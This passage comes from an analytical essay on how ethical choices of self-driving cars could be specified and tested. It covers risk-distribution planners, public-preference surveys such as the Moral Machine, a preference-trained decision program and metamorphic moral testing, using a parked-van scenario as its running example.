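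Combining the principles doesn't remove the disagreement. Suppose total risk (averaged over the three people), equality and greatest harm each have a weight of 1. If the exponent γ is 1 or 2, the car brakes. If γ is 3, the combined score is 0.30 for braking and 0.27 for swerving, so the car swerves because that score is lower. Choosing between an exponent of 2 and 3 is therefore a choice between a child and a cyclist, though few people would recognize it as one.

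If the child has a responsibility share of 0.2 for stepping out, the total for braking falls to about 0.22, while the total for swerving barely changes. This strengthens the case for hitting the child. A planner that ignores age would treat a toddler and a careless adult the same way.

A cap of 0.1 per person forbids both paths, so the planner compares their costs of risk instead. The order of the levels might still decide the choice. If the software classed braking as a collision and swerving as merely too risky, it would swerve without comparing their costs.

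A cap can do more good before the child appears. If a child steps out from behind one in every 100,000 vans, passing a van at 50 km/h gives that possible child a risk of about 2.7 in a million. A cap of one in a million would make the car slow down, but a cap of one in 100,000 would not. However, the 2022 planner adds up risks only for road users it has detected, so designers would have to add hypothetical children hidden by vans for the cap to work here.

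### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recreated from recorded traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimized only its own car's risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. With the principles weighted equally, their planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one, but exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to less.

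*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) reports the harm in simulated crashes. This version of the planner took its weights from an online survey of 247 people, mostly young men and mostly in Germany. On average, they gave 53.5% of the weight to total risk, 34.7% to the worst-off and 11.7% to equality, but individual answers varied widely. The table also includes planners that followed a single principle. "Vulnerable" means people without a vehicle body around them, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

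| Planner | Own car | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with ignoring risk, the selfish planner already achieves nearly all of the reduction in total harm. The combined planner's total is only 2% lower, but it more than halves the harm to vulnerable road users. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from them to the driverless car, but harm to people in other vehicles rises more, by 1.07 compared with 0.51 for the driverless car.

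The planner based only on protecting the worst-off did badly for nearly everyone, including vulnerable road users. It minimizes the greatest possible harm regardless of how probable that harm is, so it can allow frequent smaller injuries to avoid an unlikely disaster. The planner based only on equality protected vulnerable people best, but its total harm was a third higher than the combined planner's, because risks can be equal without being low.

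Geisslinger also tested the cap. In one scenario, a car came up behind a slow scooter on a rural road with lorries approaching. It overtook without a cap but stayed behind with a cap of one in ten million, even though it had no rule about overtaking. Across all the scenarios, total harm fell from 15.21 without a cap to 12.00 with a cap of one in 100,000, then rose to 12.73 with a cap of one in a million. Geisslinger suggests that harm rose because the simulated traffic never reacted to the car, so slowing down could cause a crash.

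Because the other vehicles did not react, they could never do their part to avoid a collision, so the scenarios also could not test the responsibility principle. There were few crashes, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, and the scenarios were much harder than normal traffic. The results show that the weights can change who gets hurt, but they don't predict injuries on real roads.

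The principles often led to similar paths, but in some scenarios the paths were more than 10 m apart after two seconds. Geisslinger thinks these may be the scenarios of most ethical interest. A practical definition of an ethically difficult situation might therefore be one where reasonable principles lead the car to different places, though which situations qualify would depend on the principles the designers include.

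### Whose estimate of the risk?

Every figure in these calculations is the driverless car's own estimate. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that other road users may face a different risk because they know less about what the car will do. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may have calculated that the gap is safe but still surprise the other driver. Their planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other people are about the car's next move.

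Tolksdorf and colleagues used 683 simulated scenarios to test a planner that balanced risk from its own perspective against risk from the perspective of other road users. Compared with a planner that considered only its own perspective, it accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for its own car and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. A planner that ignored its own perspective did worst overall. When merging, the balanced planner took a narrow gap if others could predict its movements well and otherwise waited for a larger one.

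The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of what people expect from a driverless car are still at an early stage. They also say that Geisslinger's planner ignores differences in how badly each party would be hurt. This claim seems wrong, because the planner's harm formula depends on both parties' masses. Their point about uncertainty is stronger. In the parked van case, it would be a reason to slow down early and visibly, so that the cyclist could anticipate what the car will do, rather than swerve late.

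### Where people put the car

Krügel and Uhl asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to share out risk. Each person saw one picture of a driverless car between two other road users and could slide the car left or right in 99 steps. Moving the car closer to one side raised the chance of a collision there, and the middle position made a collision least likely overall. Participants had to assume that any collision would kill everyone involved.

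On average, people moved the driverless car away from the vehicle with more passengers, even though this made a crash more likely. The shift was modest, at roughly nine steps when the driverless car was empty and the other vehicles held five passengers and one, compared with one each. People did much the same when they imagined riding in the driverless car, so they said they would accept a higher chance of dying to spare a larger group. In surveys about trolley cases, by contrast, people tend to want a car that protects them.

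In a follow-up with 108 of the participants, 92% correctly said that the middle was safest for the driverless car, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result. But imagining a risk is much easier than taking one, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the experiment with money at stake. The sample was also less ordinary than it sounds, because more than half of the 4,104 people who took part failed the control questions, according to the preprint (Krügel and Uhl, 2022).

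When the choice was between a cyclist and a car with one occupant, people gave the cyclist slightly more room, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Every collision was fatal, so the cyclist's greater vulnerability couldn't justify any extra room. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists might deserve more room because they impose less risk on others, a consideration that is also part of Geisslinger's responsibility principle.

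The experiment suggests that people care about more than avoiding collisions. It is less useful for the parked van case, where the harms differ and one person is already in immediate danger.

### When the harm estimate is wrong

Small errors can reverse a choice based on total risk. If the cyclist's expected harm is 0.35 instead of 0.4, the total for swerving falls from 0.29 to 0.265, and the car swerves instead of braking. A defender of the method can rightly reply that when two totals are this close, choosing the wrong one adds very little risk overall, but the choice makes a large difference to the child and the cyclist.

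No planner is likely to estimate harm that accurately. Goodall cites research showing that a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old, and that being drunk doubles the risk. Geisslinger and colleagues leave age out of their planner to avoid discrimination, so it will underestimate the harm to older people.

The Munich planner's probabilities are also incomplete. They account for uncertainty about where people will go, but not about whether the sensors have identified them correctly. In the Uber crash in Tempe, a planner with separate harm curves for vehicles and cyclists would have changed its harm estimate each time the software reclassified the pedestrian.

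### The motorcyclist in the helmet

Even perfect estimates can lead to unfair choices. In Patrick Lin's helmet example, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists aims for the one wearing a helmet, who is worse off for having been careful. Lin warns that some riders might stop wearing helmets as a result.

The other principles don't help. Suppose each rider would have a 50% chance of being hit if the car went toward them, with a harm of 0.4 for the helmeted rider and 0.8 for the other. The risks are 0.20 and 0.40. Going toward the helmeted rider gives the lower total, the lower maximum and the smaller difference between the riders' risks. The responsibility principle could change the total if riding without a helmet counted as creating the danger, but the share would have to exceed one half, which seems very high for someone who has endangered mainly themselves.

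Designers can leave helmets out of the calculation, as Geisslinger and colleagues do by using only mass, speed, angle and area of impact. The two riders then count as facing equal risk, and the car must choose between them on another basis. But including mass raises a similar problem, because people in heavy vehicles are better protected and so the calculation favours hitting them. This is easier to defend than putting helmet wearers at a disadvantage, since a heavy vehicle also endangers others more, while a helmet endangers nobody.

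A car will very rarely have to choose between two motorcyclists, so the objection matters more in ordinary traffic, where a planner that recognized helmets could leave helmeted riders a little less room every time it passed them. Leaving helmets out of the calculation seems worth the small loss of accuracy.

### Risk moved onto people who never agreed to it

Swerving at the parked van raises the cyclist's risk from 0 to 0.20, and the cyclist has no say in it. A similar transfer of risk can happen on any motorway. Another Google patent describes a car that drives between a lorry and a small car and moves towards the small car, because hitting it would do less damage. Goodall points out that over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes. If poorer people tend to own smaller cars, they would bear more of the risk, although nobody intended that.

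Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, argue that when designers move risk from some people to others, they must justify the transfer explicitly, even if total risk falls. They compare it to compulsory vaccination, which reduces deaths overall but harms a few vulnerable people. They describe several "risk profiles", or ways of balancing one risk against another:

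- **Fairness in improvement** aims to reduce every risk by a similar amount.
- **Fairness in outcome** aims to bring all risks to a similar level, so it tackles the greatest first.
- **Long-term benefit** accepts more risk now in return for fewer deaths later.
- **External transfer** accepts more risk in one part of a system to reduce it in the whole.

They would use long-term benefit only to refine another profile, the one a company would need if it wanted to release cars that were still more dangerous than human drivers.

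The first two profiles can conflict. In Goodall's imaginary example, deaths fall from 90 to 30 among car occupants but rise from 10 to 15 among cyclists. Fairness in improvement rules this out. Fairness in outcome could allow it if deaths are compared, since the two tolls end up closer together. But if risk per kilometre is compared, and occupants travel 50 times as far as cyclists, a cyclist already faces more than five times an occupant's risk before the change, and the change widens the gap. Anyone applying fairness in outcome must first decide whether to compare deaths, risk per kilometre or something else.

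Designers would record such decisions in what Menon and Alexander call an "ethics case", modelled on the safety case engineers use to argue that a system is acceptably safe. The ethics case would name the chosen risk profile, show how design decisions follow from it and identify behaviour that conflicts with it. In the parked van example, a company would have to state how much risk its cars may transfer to a cyclist to spare a child, and why.

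Writing this down doesn't mean the cyclist has consented. Krügel and Uhl suggest that a driving algorithm trained on the judgements of a representative sample could express a kind of collective agreement. That may be the closest anyone can get on a public road, where it is impossible to ask each person. However, an average of many people's judgements doesn't show that the people who bear the risk agree, and cyclists may be a small minority of those asked. Menon and Alexander suggest that certification in some fields, including cars, should include an explanation of the system's ethical behaviour. Cyclists would then at least know how much risk the cars may put on them, and could object.

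## Can public judgement supply the specification?

Krügel and Uhl's idea of training a car on the judgements of a representative sample is one version of a broader proposal to base the specification on public judgement. Several groups of researchers have asked the public for their views because philosophers disagree about the right principle, engineers have no special authority to choose one, and people may refuse to use a car whose choices they find unacceptable. The answers could show which situations are difficult, because people would disagree about those, and they could also show what the car should do. Nearly all the research has concentrated on what the car should do.

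### Approving of a car and wanting to ride in it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) describes six online surveys of Americans, with 1,928 participants in all. In the first survey, 76% said it would be more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save, and only 23% approved when it would save one.

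People were much less willing to buy a car that minimized casualties than one that always protected its passengers. In one survey, they imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 19 for the car that minimized casualties and 50 for the one that protected its passengers. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to minimize casualties. The median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

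Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person would like everyone else's car to minimize casualties while their own protects them. A law could require every car to minimize casualties, but it could also lead to more deaths by putting people off buying driverless cars. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and a casualty-minimizing rule would prevent another 50. If the rule delayed the cars by a year, it would take 200 years to make up for the lives lost.

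The participants were paid 25 cents each and had to imagine a product that nobody could yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that attitudes may change. Choosing a ride in a driverless taxi may also feel different from buying a car that might kill its owner. Even so, it is hard to program "what people want" when the same people gave one answer as citizens and another as passengers, because a specification cannot satisfy both.

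### Forty million decisions

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched a website called the Moral Machine. It showed visitors a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone and asked them to choose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Either choice would kill one group of up to five characters and spare another.

Software built the dilemmas from nine factors. Six described the characters: species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the car had to swerve to spare them, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Visitors answered 13 dilemmas in a session. One was entirely random, and the other 12 included two for each character factor, with the remaining three factors set at random. The software could generate about 26 million dilemmas.

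Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Someone who spares a child crossing legally over a pensioner crossing on red may care about age or about the law, so the researchers averaged over many dilemmas to separate the two. For each factor, they calculated how much more often people spared one group than the other, such as the young over the old. The difference for age was 0.49, which means that people spared the young about three times in four. People also strongly preferred sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and staying on course.

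If people choose to spare the young three times in four on average, three quarters of them might always spare the young while the rest always spare the old, which would be a settled disagreement between people. Alternatively, nearly everyone might decide case by case, which would suggest that other details of the situation matter.

The averages also varied between countries. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

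- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe;
- an Eastern cluster, with countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia;
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories that France once ruled.

The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. People in countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. People in more unequal countries distinguished more between characters of high and low status.

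The respondents chose to visit the website, so they may not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word. They add that a government may reasonably refuse to follow the preference for sparing the young, which German law forbids cars to act on. But they think that government should be ready to explain itself when a car kills a child.

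A more basic limit is that every scenario treated the characters' ages and fates as certain and began after any chance to slow the car had passed.

### Letting people ask for equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave people no way to say that a factor should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered, using roughly representative samples from the United States and Britain. About half of the participants had to choose which group a car should save. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% of them did so for men and women, as did around 80% for children and elderly people.

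In a reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team objected that the wording favoured equality because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. The team argued that an equally accurate third option would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender. The question about obeying the law was the only one on which a majority, 53.1%, wanted the car to favour one group.

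The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who, after their 13 dilemmas, adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should count. The midpoint meant equal treatment. It was the most common choice for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age. Users chose it for social status even though they had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. Each slider started at the preference the website had inferred from the user's answers, which may have discouraged people from moving it to the middle.

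Both methods therefore support requiring a car to ignore gender, fitness and social status. Testers can check this by changing only one of these traits in a pedestrian. The methods give different results for age, where the public's answer seems to depend on how researchers ask.

### Judging ordinary driving

Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023), in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, argue that trolley cases are a poor way to collect moral judgements. Some people find them funny, and choosing between an old woman and an infant on a screen can feel like a video game. The cases are also far from everyday driving, and they leave out the driver's character and intentions. The paper proposes showing people minor traffic incidents in virtual reality instead, and varying the driver's character (the agent), whether the driver obeys the rules (the deed) and how things turn out (the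 consequences).

Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, tried this with written scenes and 274 philosophers. In one scene, a parent is late taking a child to school and the traffic light turns yellow. The parent is either caring or abusive and either stops or speeds up. The child then arrives on time, or a minor accident makes the child miss school. The philosophers rated the driver's conduct from 1 to 10. On average, good drivers who kept the rules scored 7.8 and bad drivers who broke them scored 2.9. Good drivers who broke the rules and bad drivers who kept them scored almost the same, at 4.6 and 4.7.

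The philosophers' preferred moral theories made no detectable difference to how they weighed the three things. Pflanzer and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that people could agree on guidelines for cars. Only 37 of the philosophers leaned towards rule-based ethics, so the study could easily have missed a difference. But *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) found the same with 457 ethicists, split about evenly between three theories.

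The later study also shows how easily these judgements can change. Half of the ethicists read the scenes and half watched them as video clips.

| Average rating (1 to 10) | Written scene | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Driver keeps the rules | 3.79 | 4.94 |
| Driver breaks the rules | 5.17 | 3.28 |
| No collision | 5.47 | 4.18 |
| Collision | 3.50 | 4.05 |

Ethicists who watched the video preferred drivers who kept the rules, but those who read the text preferred drivers who broke them. The text result contradicts the earlier study, in which philosophers who read much the same scenes clearly preferred rule-keeping. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation. An engineer who wanted to know how much a traffic rule should count against other goals would get opposite answers from the video and the text.

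The driver's character had the most consistent effect, including among 146 students who watched the scenes on a 360-degree screen. However, all the drivers were human, and the scenes signalled their character with strong cues such as cruelty to a child. A driverless car can be pushy or courteous at a junction, but it has no behaviour outside driving for people to judge.

The scenes also told people how each incident ended. Pflanzer and colleagues point out that this can lead to moral luck, the tendency to judge the same conduct more harshly when it happens to end badly. Many people would probably blame a car for passing the van at 50 km/h if a child then stepped out, but hardly notice its speed if nobody did. Judgements made when the outcome is known are therefore a poor guide to how fast the car should go.

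### Choosing the features first

Researchers could also ask people which features should matter before asking them to choose between outcomes. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, do this as part of a framework called augmented utilitarianism. It keeps the utilitarian idea of giving each outcome a score, but the score can also depend on the action and on the agent performing it. In the simplest version, the value of a situation *x* is

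*U*(*x*) = Σ *wᵢ* *uᵢ*(*Aᵢ*(*x*)),

where *Aᵢ* is an attribute such as physical harm, *uᵢ* converts it into a value and *wᵢ* is its weight. Society is supposed to supply the attributes and weights, and to revise them as its values change.

Gros and colleagues took their first list of attributes from biomedical ethics, because doctors also have to decide who gets scarce help. They then showed 100 people on a university campus pairs of scenarios, one critical and one not. In a typical critical scenario, an empty car's brakes fail in front of a crosswalk where a cashier and a lawyer are crossing. Participants rated the relevance of each attribute from 1 to 5, explained their ratings and could propose others.

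| Attribute | Critical scenarios | Non-critical scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Gros and colleagues suggest that the weights may need to change when a situation becomes critical. This could cause trouble at the parked van, where the situation looks non-critical until the child steps out. In non-critical situations, people rated damage to the car as nearly as relevant as physical harm. A planner that used those ratings as weights would give injuries the most weight only in the last 15 m, when the car could no longer stop. However, the ratings are not really weights, because they show that people consider physical harm more relevant than arrival time, but not how many seconds of delay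 are worth accepting to avoid a given risk of injury.

When asked whether the list was complete, participants split 51 to 49. Many of those who found it incomplete wanted the car to consider its surroundings, and Gros and colleagues added two attributes, environmental harm (which includes animals and property) and energy efficiency. The sample was small and all the participants were under 35, so the ratings are little evidence of what the wider public thinks. The method is more promising than the ratings because it lets people object to the list, although their objections still depend on what the scenarios bring to mind. For example, participants are unlikely to propose a police officer's authority as an attribute if no scenario includes an officer.

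### A program trained on two people's preferences

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained software directly on people's preferences. Their program takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and it chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

The team wrote scenarios according to a codebook, a set of rules for constructing a scenario and deciding which action is correct in it. Two graders applied the rules independently. When they disagreed, the team looked for a gap or ambiguity, revised the rules and the scenarios, and ran another round of grading. The team repeated this until the graders were consistent enough, but kept no statistics on how often they agreed.

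The finished set had 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each was a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each direction. Under the codebook, each scenario's casualty-minimizing label was the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. This was "swerve left" in 100 scenarios, "stay on course" in 60 and "swerve right" in 40. The team also trained the program on a second set of labels, called Kantian, which were all "stay on course". The program learned these easily, which shows only that the training procedure worked.

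Human preferences came from two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied utilitarian or Kantian ethics. They compared pairs of actions and said which was more ethically appropriate. From these comparisons a second network, the reward model, learned to give each action a score *R*, so that the probability of a rater preferring action A to action B was

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*R*A − *R*B))).

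If A scores one point more than B, for example, the model predicts that a rater will prefer A 73% of the time. The program then learned to choose actions with high rewards. The raters' preferences made up 70% of the reward, and fixed safety constraints made up the other 30%.

After two million training steps, the program's choice matched the casualty-minimizing label in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). It never swerved left. Half of the labels were "swerve left", so a program that always swerved left would have scored about 50%. When the team removed the human feedback and trained the program on the simulated environment's own reward, the match rate peaked at 90.3%. A test on 40 scenarios can only give multiples of 2.5%, so the 90.3% presumably comes from the training runs, and the two percentages may not be directly comparable.

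Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm, and that the program "learned human ethics as humans practice it". But in a graph caption they attribute the result to the reward model overfitting to noise in the preferences, which would make it a training failure. Some details suggest that it was. If the program had learned a dislike of redirecting harm, it should have avoided swerving in either direction, yet it still swerved right. The label also counts only pedestrians, so sacrificing the passenger to spare them should usually have matched the label. The paper doesn't report how often the raters themselves rejected the casualty-minimizing action, which would be the most useful figure.

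Two raters are enough to show that behaviour can depart from a written rule after feedback from particular people. They cannot show what people in general prefer, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 70% of the public would want the car to swerve in some scenario. If two people were picked at random, there would be a 49% chance that both held the majority view, a 42% chance that they disagreed and a 9% chance that both held the minority view. A program trained on their feedback could therefore learn the opposite of what most people want, and nothing in its training would reveal the mistake. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) also provide evidence against generalizing from this pair. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, they found that people in a virtual driving study generally spared the larger number.

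The 90.3% figure shows that a network can learn to minimize casualties when its reward favours doing so. It doesn't show that the program behaves more ethically without human feedback either, because the raters were supposed to help decide whether the car should minimize casualties.

### Preferences without reasons

These studies are all weakened by the fact that researchers choose most of the relevant features before anyone answers. The Moral Machine's users could weigh fitness against social status but could not ask why the car was going so fast. Later studies can also reuse these choices. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) generated 10,000 scenarios from the same nine factors and scored language models by how closely their preferences matched the human averages. Other things being equal, a model that ignored social status would score worse than one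 that shared the users' bias.

A defender of surveys can reply that every specification leaves things out. Geisslinger and colleagues decided that their planner would consider mass but not age, and Censi and colleagues chose which rules went into their rulebook. A survey at least lets thousands of people react to the choice, and open questions like those of Gros and colleagues let them correct it. This is a good reply to the charge that surveys are uniquely biased, but a defender who makes it concedes that someone other than the public has to draw up the first list.

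A more basic objection is that preferences are not justifications. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that learning values from data like the Moral Machine's means moving away, at least partly, from philosophical ethics. Even engineers who might not mind that need the reasons behind a preference, because the car will meet situations that no survey included. Gros and colleagues point out that people may spare a child because children are less able to get out of the way, or because everyone should have the chance to live a certain number of years. Both reasons favour a child over a healthy adult, but the first favours a 70-year-old in a wheelchair over a healthy 20-year-old, while the second favours the 20-year-old. The Moral Machine's averages don't show which reason people had in mind.

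Someone must also decide which preferences to discard. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The answers might have revealed a racial bias, but few people would want a car to act on it. The public can also help decide what to discard. When Bigman and Gray offered people a choice between two cars, 89.9% preferred the one that ignored age, gender and status. People can evidently reject their own forced choices when those choices are stated as a policy, and their judgement of the policy seems the better guide.

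Public judgement is therefore more useful for ruling out specifications than for writing one. It gives good reason to reject a car that considers gender or social status, and companies can use it to predict which decisions they will have to defend. It could also help researchers find the difficult situations if they treated disagreement as a finding. Mbrice and colleagues used disagreement to improve their codebook, but they revised the scenarios as well as the rules until the graders agreed, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

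None of these surveys asked how fast a car should pass a parked van. A survey that did would have to describe the street before any child appears, and give the chance that one will step out, the likely impact speed and the delay from slowing down. Few people can weigh a chance of one in 100,000 against a delay of 2.4 s by intuition, so the answers would probably shift with the wording, as they did for age and traffic rules. But they would at least concern a decision the car has time to make.

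## How can a car be tested when the right answer is disputed?

Suppose a car slows from 50 km/h to 38 km/h as the parked van comes into view, and no child appears. The tester has a complete record of the run but still has to decide whether the car passed. Engineers call whatever they use to decide this a test oracle. A table of correct sums can be the oracle for a pocket calculator, but nobody has such a table for driving. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes the missing oracle as a major bottleneck in testing driving systems.

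In an ethically difficult situation, people disagree about what the right answer is, and more computing doesn't help. This differs from a problem that has a right answer nobody has worked out yet, such as finding the best path through a junction with nine moving vehicles, where more computing or more careful labelling can help.

A tester can fail some behaviour without knowing the full answer. The rulebooks for the parked van differed on braking and swerving, but under all of them it was better to slow down beforehand and unacceptable to neither brake nor steer. Testers call a standard like this a partial oracle. It fails behaviour that every party to the dispute rejects, but it passes both the car that hits the child and the car that hits the cyclist.

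### Comparing one run with another

Computer scientists devised metamorphic testing for programs whose correct output is hard to establish. A tester may not know the sine of 40°, but does know that it equals the sine of 140°. If a program gives different answers for the two, at least one is wrong. The rule that the two sines must be equal is called a metamorphic relation. Passing the test doesn't prove the program correct, since a program that always answered 0.3 would also pass.

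DeepRoad, an early tool for driving, changes the surroundings in a road scene, such as the weather, and looks for inconsistent driving. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes several successors. One, Decictor, makes small changes that don't alter the best path and reports any car that then departs from it. Others apply the method to drones.

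The same idea works for the parked van, because people who disagree about the child and the cyclist can still agree on how a change to the street should affect the car's approach:

| Change to the scenario | Car's approach speed should be |
|---|---|
| A longer van hides more of the kerb | The same or lower |
| The road is wet | The same or lower |
| A cyclist now blocks the way round on the left | The same or lower |
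| The cyclist is a woman instead of a man | The same |

A car that passed every van at 60 km/h would satisfy all four relations, so a tester would also need an upper limit on speed. But a tester can say that a car has a fault if it passes a longer van faster than a shorter one, without settling an ethical argument.

### Four moral relations

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, apply metamorphic testing to unavoidable collisions. They accept that no moral principles are universal, so they look for widely shared ones in the Moral Machine, the German ethics commission and two social science theories of basic values. They arrive at four principles and turn each into a relation that software can check. In these relations, *s* is a scenario and *π*(*s*) is the path the car drives in it.

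- **Fairness.** The car should treat different people equally. If two scenarios share their ordinary features *r*, such as speed, and differ only in protected characteristics *p*, such as age, gender or skin tone, the car must drive the same path in both: if *r*(*s*₁) = *r*(*s*₂) and *p*(*s*₁) ≠ *p*(*s*₂), then *π*(*s*₁) = *π*(*s*₂).
- **Humans before animals.** If a scenario contains a person and an animal, the car must be less likely to hit the person: Pr[hits human] < Pr[hits animal].
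- **Numbers.** If lane 1 contains fewer people than lane 2, casualties must not exceed the number in lane 1: if *l*₁(*s*) < *l*₂(*s*), then Cas(*π*(*s*)) ≤ *l*₁(*s*).
- **Traffic law.** If the people in lane 1 are breaking a traffic rule and those in lane 2 are not, the car must be more likely to hit someone in lane 1: Pr₁[hits human] > Pr₂[hits human].

The testing procedure has four steps:

1. The software picks scenarios from an existing pool.
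2. It mutates each one by changing the people's characteristics, the kinds of character, their number or whether they are obeying the law.
3. It runs the original and the mutated version in a simulator.
4. It checks the relations. It saves any violation as an "immoral-revealing test case" and otherwise uses the results to guide further mutations.

Tang and colleagues tried this on the driving system built into VTD, a commercial simulator, and describe two violations. In one, a woman stood on a zebra crossing in front of the car and a girl stood in the lane to the left. The car started at 100 km/h so that it could not avoid a collision, and it tended to hit the girl instead of the woman. In the other, the car faced a pedestrian and a boar on the crossing and hit the pedestrian.

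The formulas need some repair. A car that stops in time for both the pedestrian and the boar has zero chance of hitting either. Zero is not less than zero, so this faultless car breaks the second relation. The traffic-law relation has the same flaw. Both relations make sense only if the tester has first shown that the car could not avoid everyone. The numbers relation doesn't have this problem, because a car that hits nobody causes no casualties.

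The traffic-law principle also has the weakest support. Tang and colleagues base it on a survey in which 86% of respondents would hit a young girl crossing on red rather than an elderly woman crossing on green. But the girl was straight ahead, and the car would have had to swerve to hit the woman, so respondents may have been favouring the law, the old, or staying in lane. Bigman and Gray, who did offer equal treatment as an option, found only a narrow majority for favouring pedestrians who obeyed the law.

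### Three jaywalkers and one law-abiding pedestrian

Suppose three people are crossing illegally in one lane, one person is crossing legally in the other, and the car must hit one group. The numbers relation allows at most one casualty, so the car must always hit the person crossing legally. The traffic-law relation requires the car to be more likely to hit the jaywalkers, so no car can satisfy both relations.

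Tang and colleagues apply the numbers relation only when all other attributes, such as age and gender, are the same in both lanes. If obeying the law counts as one of these attributes, the contradiction disappears, because the mixed case is no longer tested. But a situation is ethically difficult when accepted principles conflict, and this reading would exclude those cases. The remaining tests would cover choices such as three people against one otherwise identical person. It is useful to know if a car gets these wrong, but the right answers were never much in dispute.

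A tester could check how a car handles the mixed cases without deciding which group it should spare. Adding a person to a group should not make the car more likely to hit that group. A car that spares two jaywalkers at the expense of one law-abiding pedestrian should therefore also spare three. People can accept this rule whether they think the number of people matters a great deal or hardly at all.

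Running the scenario with one to five jaywalkers would also show at what number the car switches from hitting them to hitting the other pedestrian. That number shows how much weight the car gives to obeying the law, even if no engineer chose that weight. The test can't establish whether the weight is right, but it gives regulators and the public a definite number to debate.

### A choice or a swerve?

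In the simulated crash, the car may have hit the girl because of where she stood. The woman was directly ahead. A car that always steers left to avoid an obstacle would miss the woman and hit whoever was in the left lane, regardless of age.

The obvious control is to swap the woman and the girl. If the car swerves left again and hits the woman, position explains the result. The car would also satisfy the fairness relation, because it drove the same path in two scenarios that differed only in who stood where. Finding a violation of that relation therefore requires more than one arrangement, and Tang and colleagues describe only one.

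If the car hits the girl in both positions, perception may still be the cause. Tang and colleagues cite research in which detection software missed children at a rate 20.14% higher than adults. The planner can't avoid someone who isn't on its list of objects. The tester can check this by bypassing the sensors and giving the planner a correct list. If the car then treats the two alike, the fault is in perception, and engineers should look at the training images. If it still hits the girl, they should look at the planner.

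Either fault is bad for children, so a regulator may not care much which it is. But only a fault in the planner would show that the car weighs a child's life differently from an adult's, and the published result doesn't establish that the planner is at fault. The boar case needs the same controls. The paper also doesn't report how many times either case was run, although two of its four relations compare probabilities, which a tester can estimate only by repeating a scenario many times.

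### Tests of common sense

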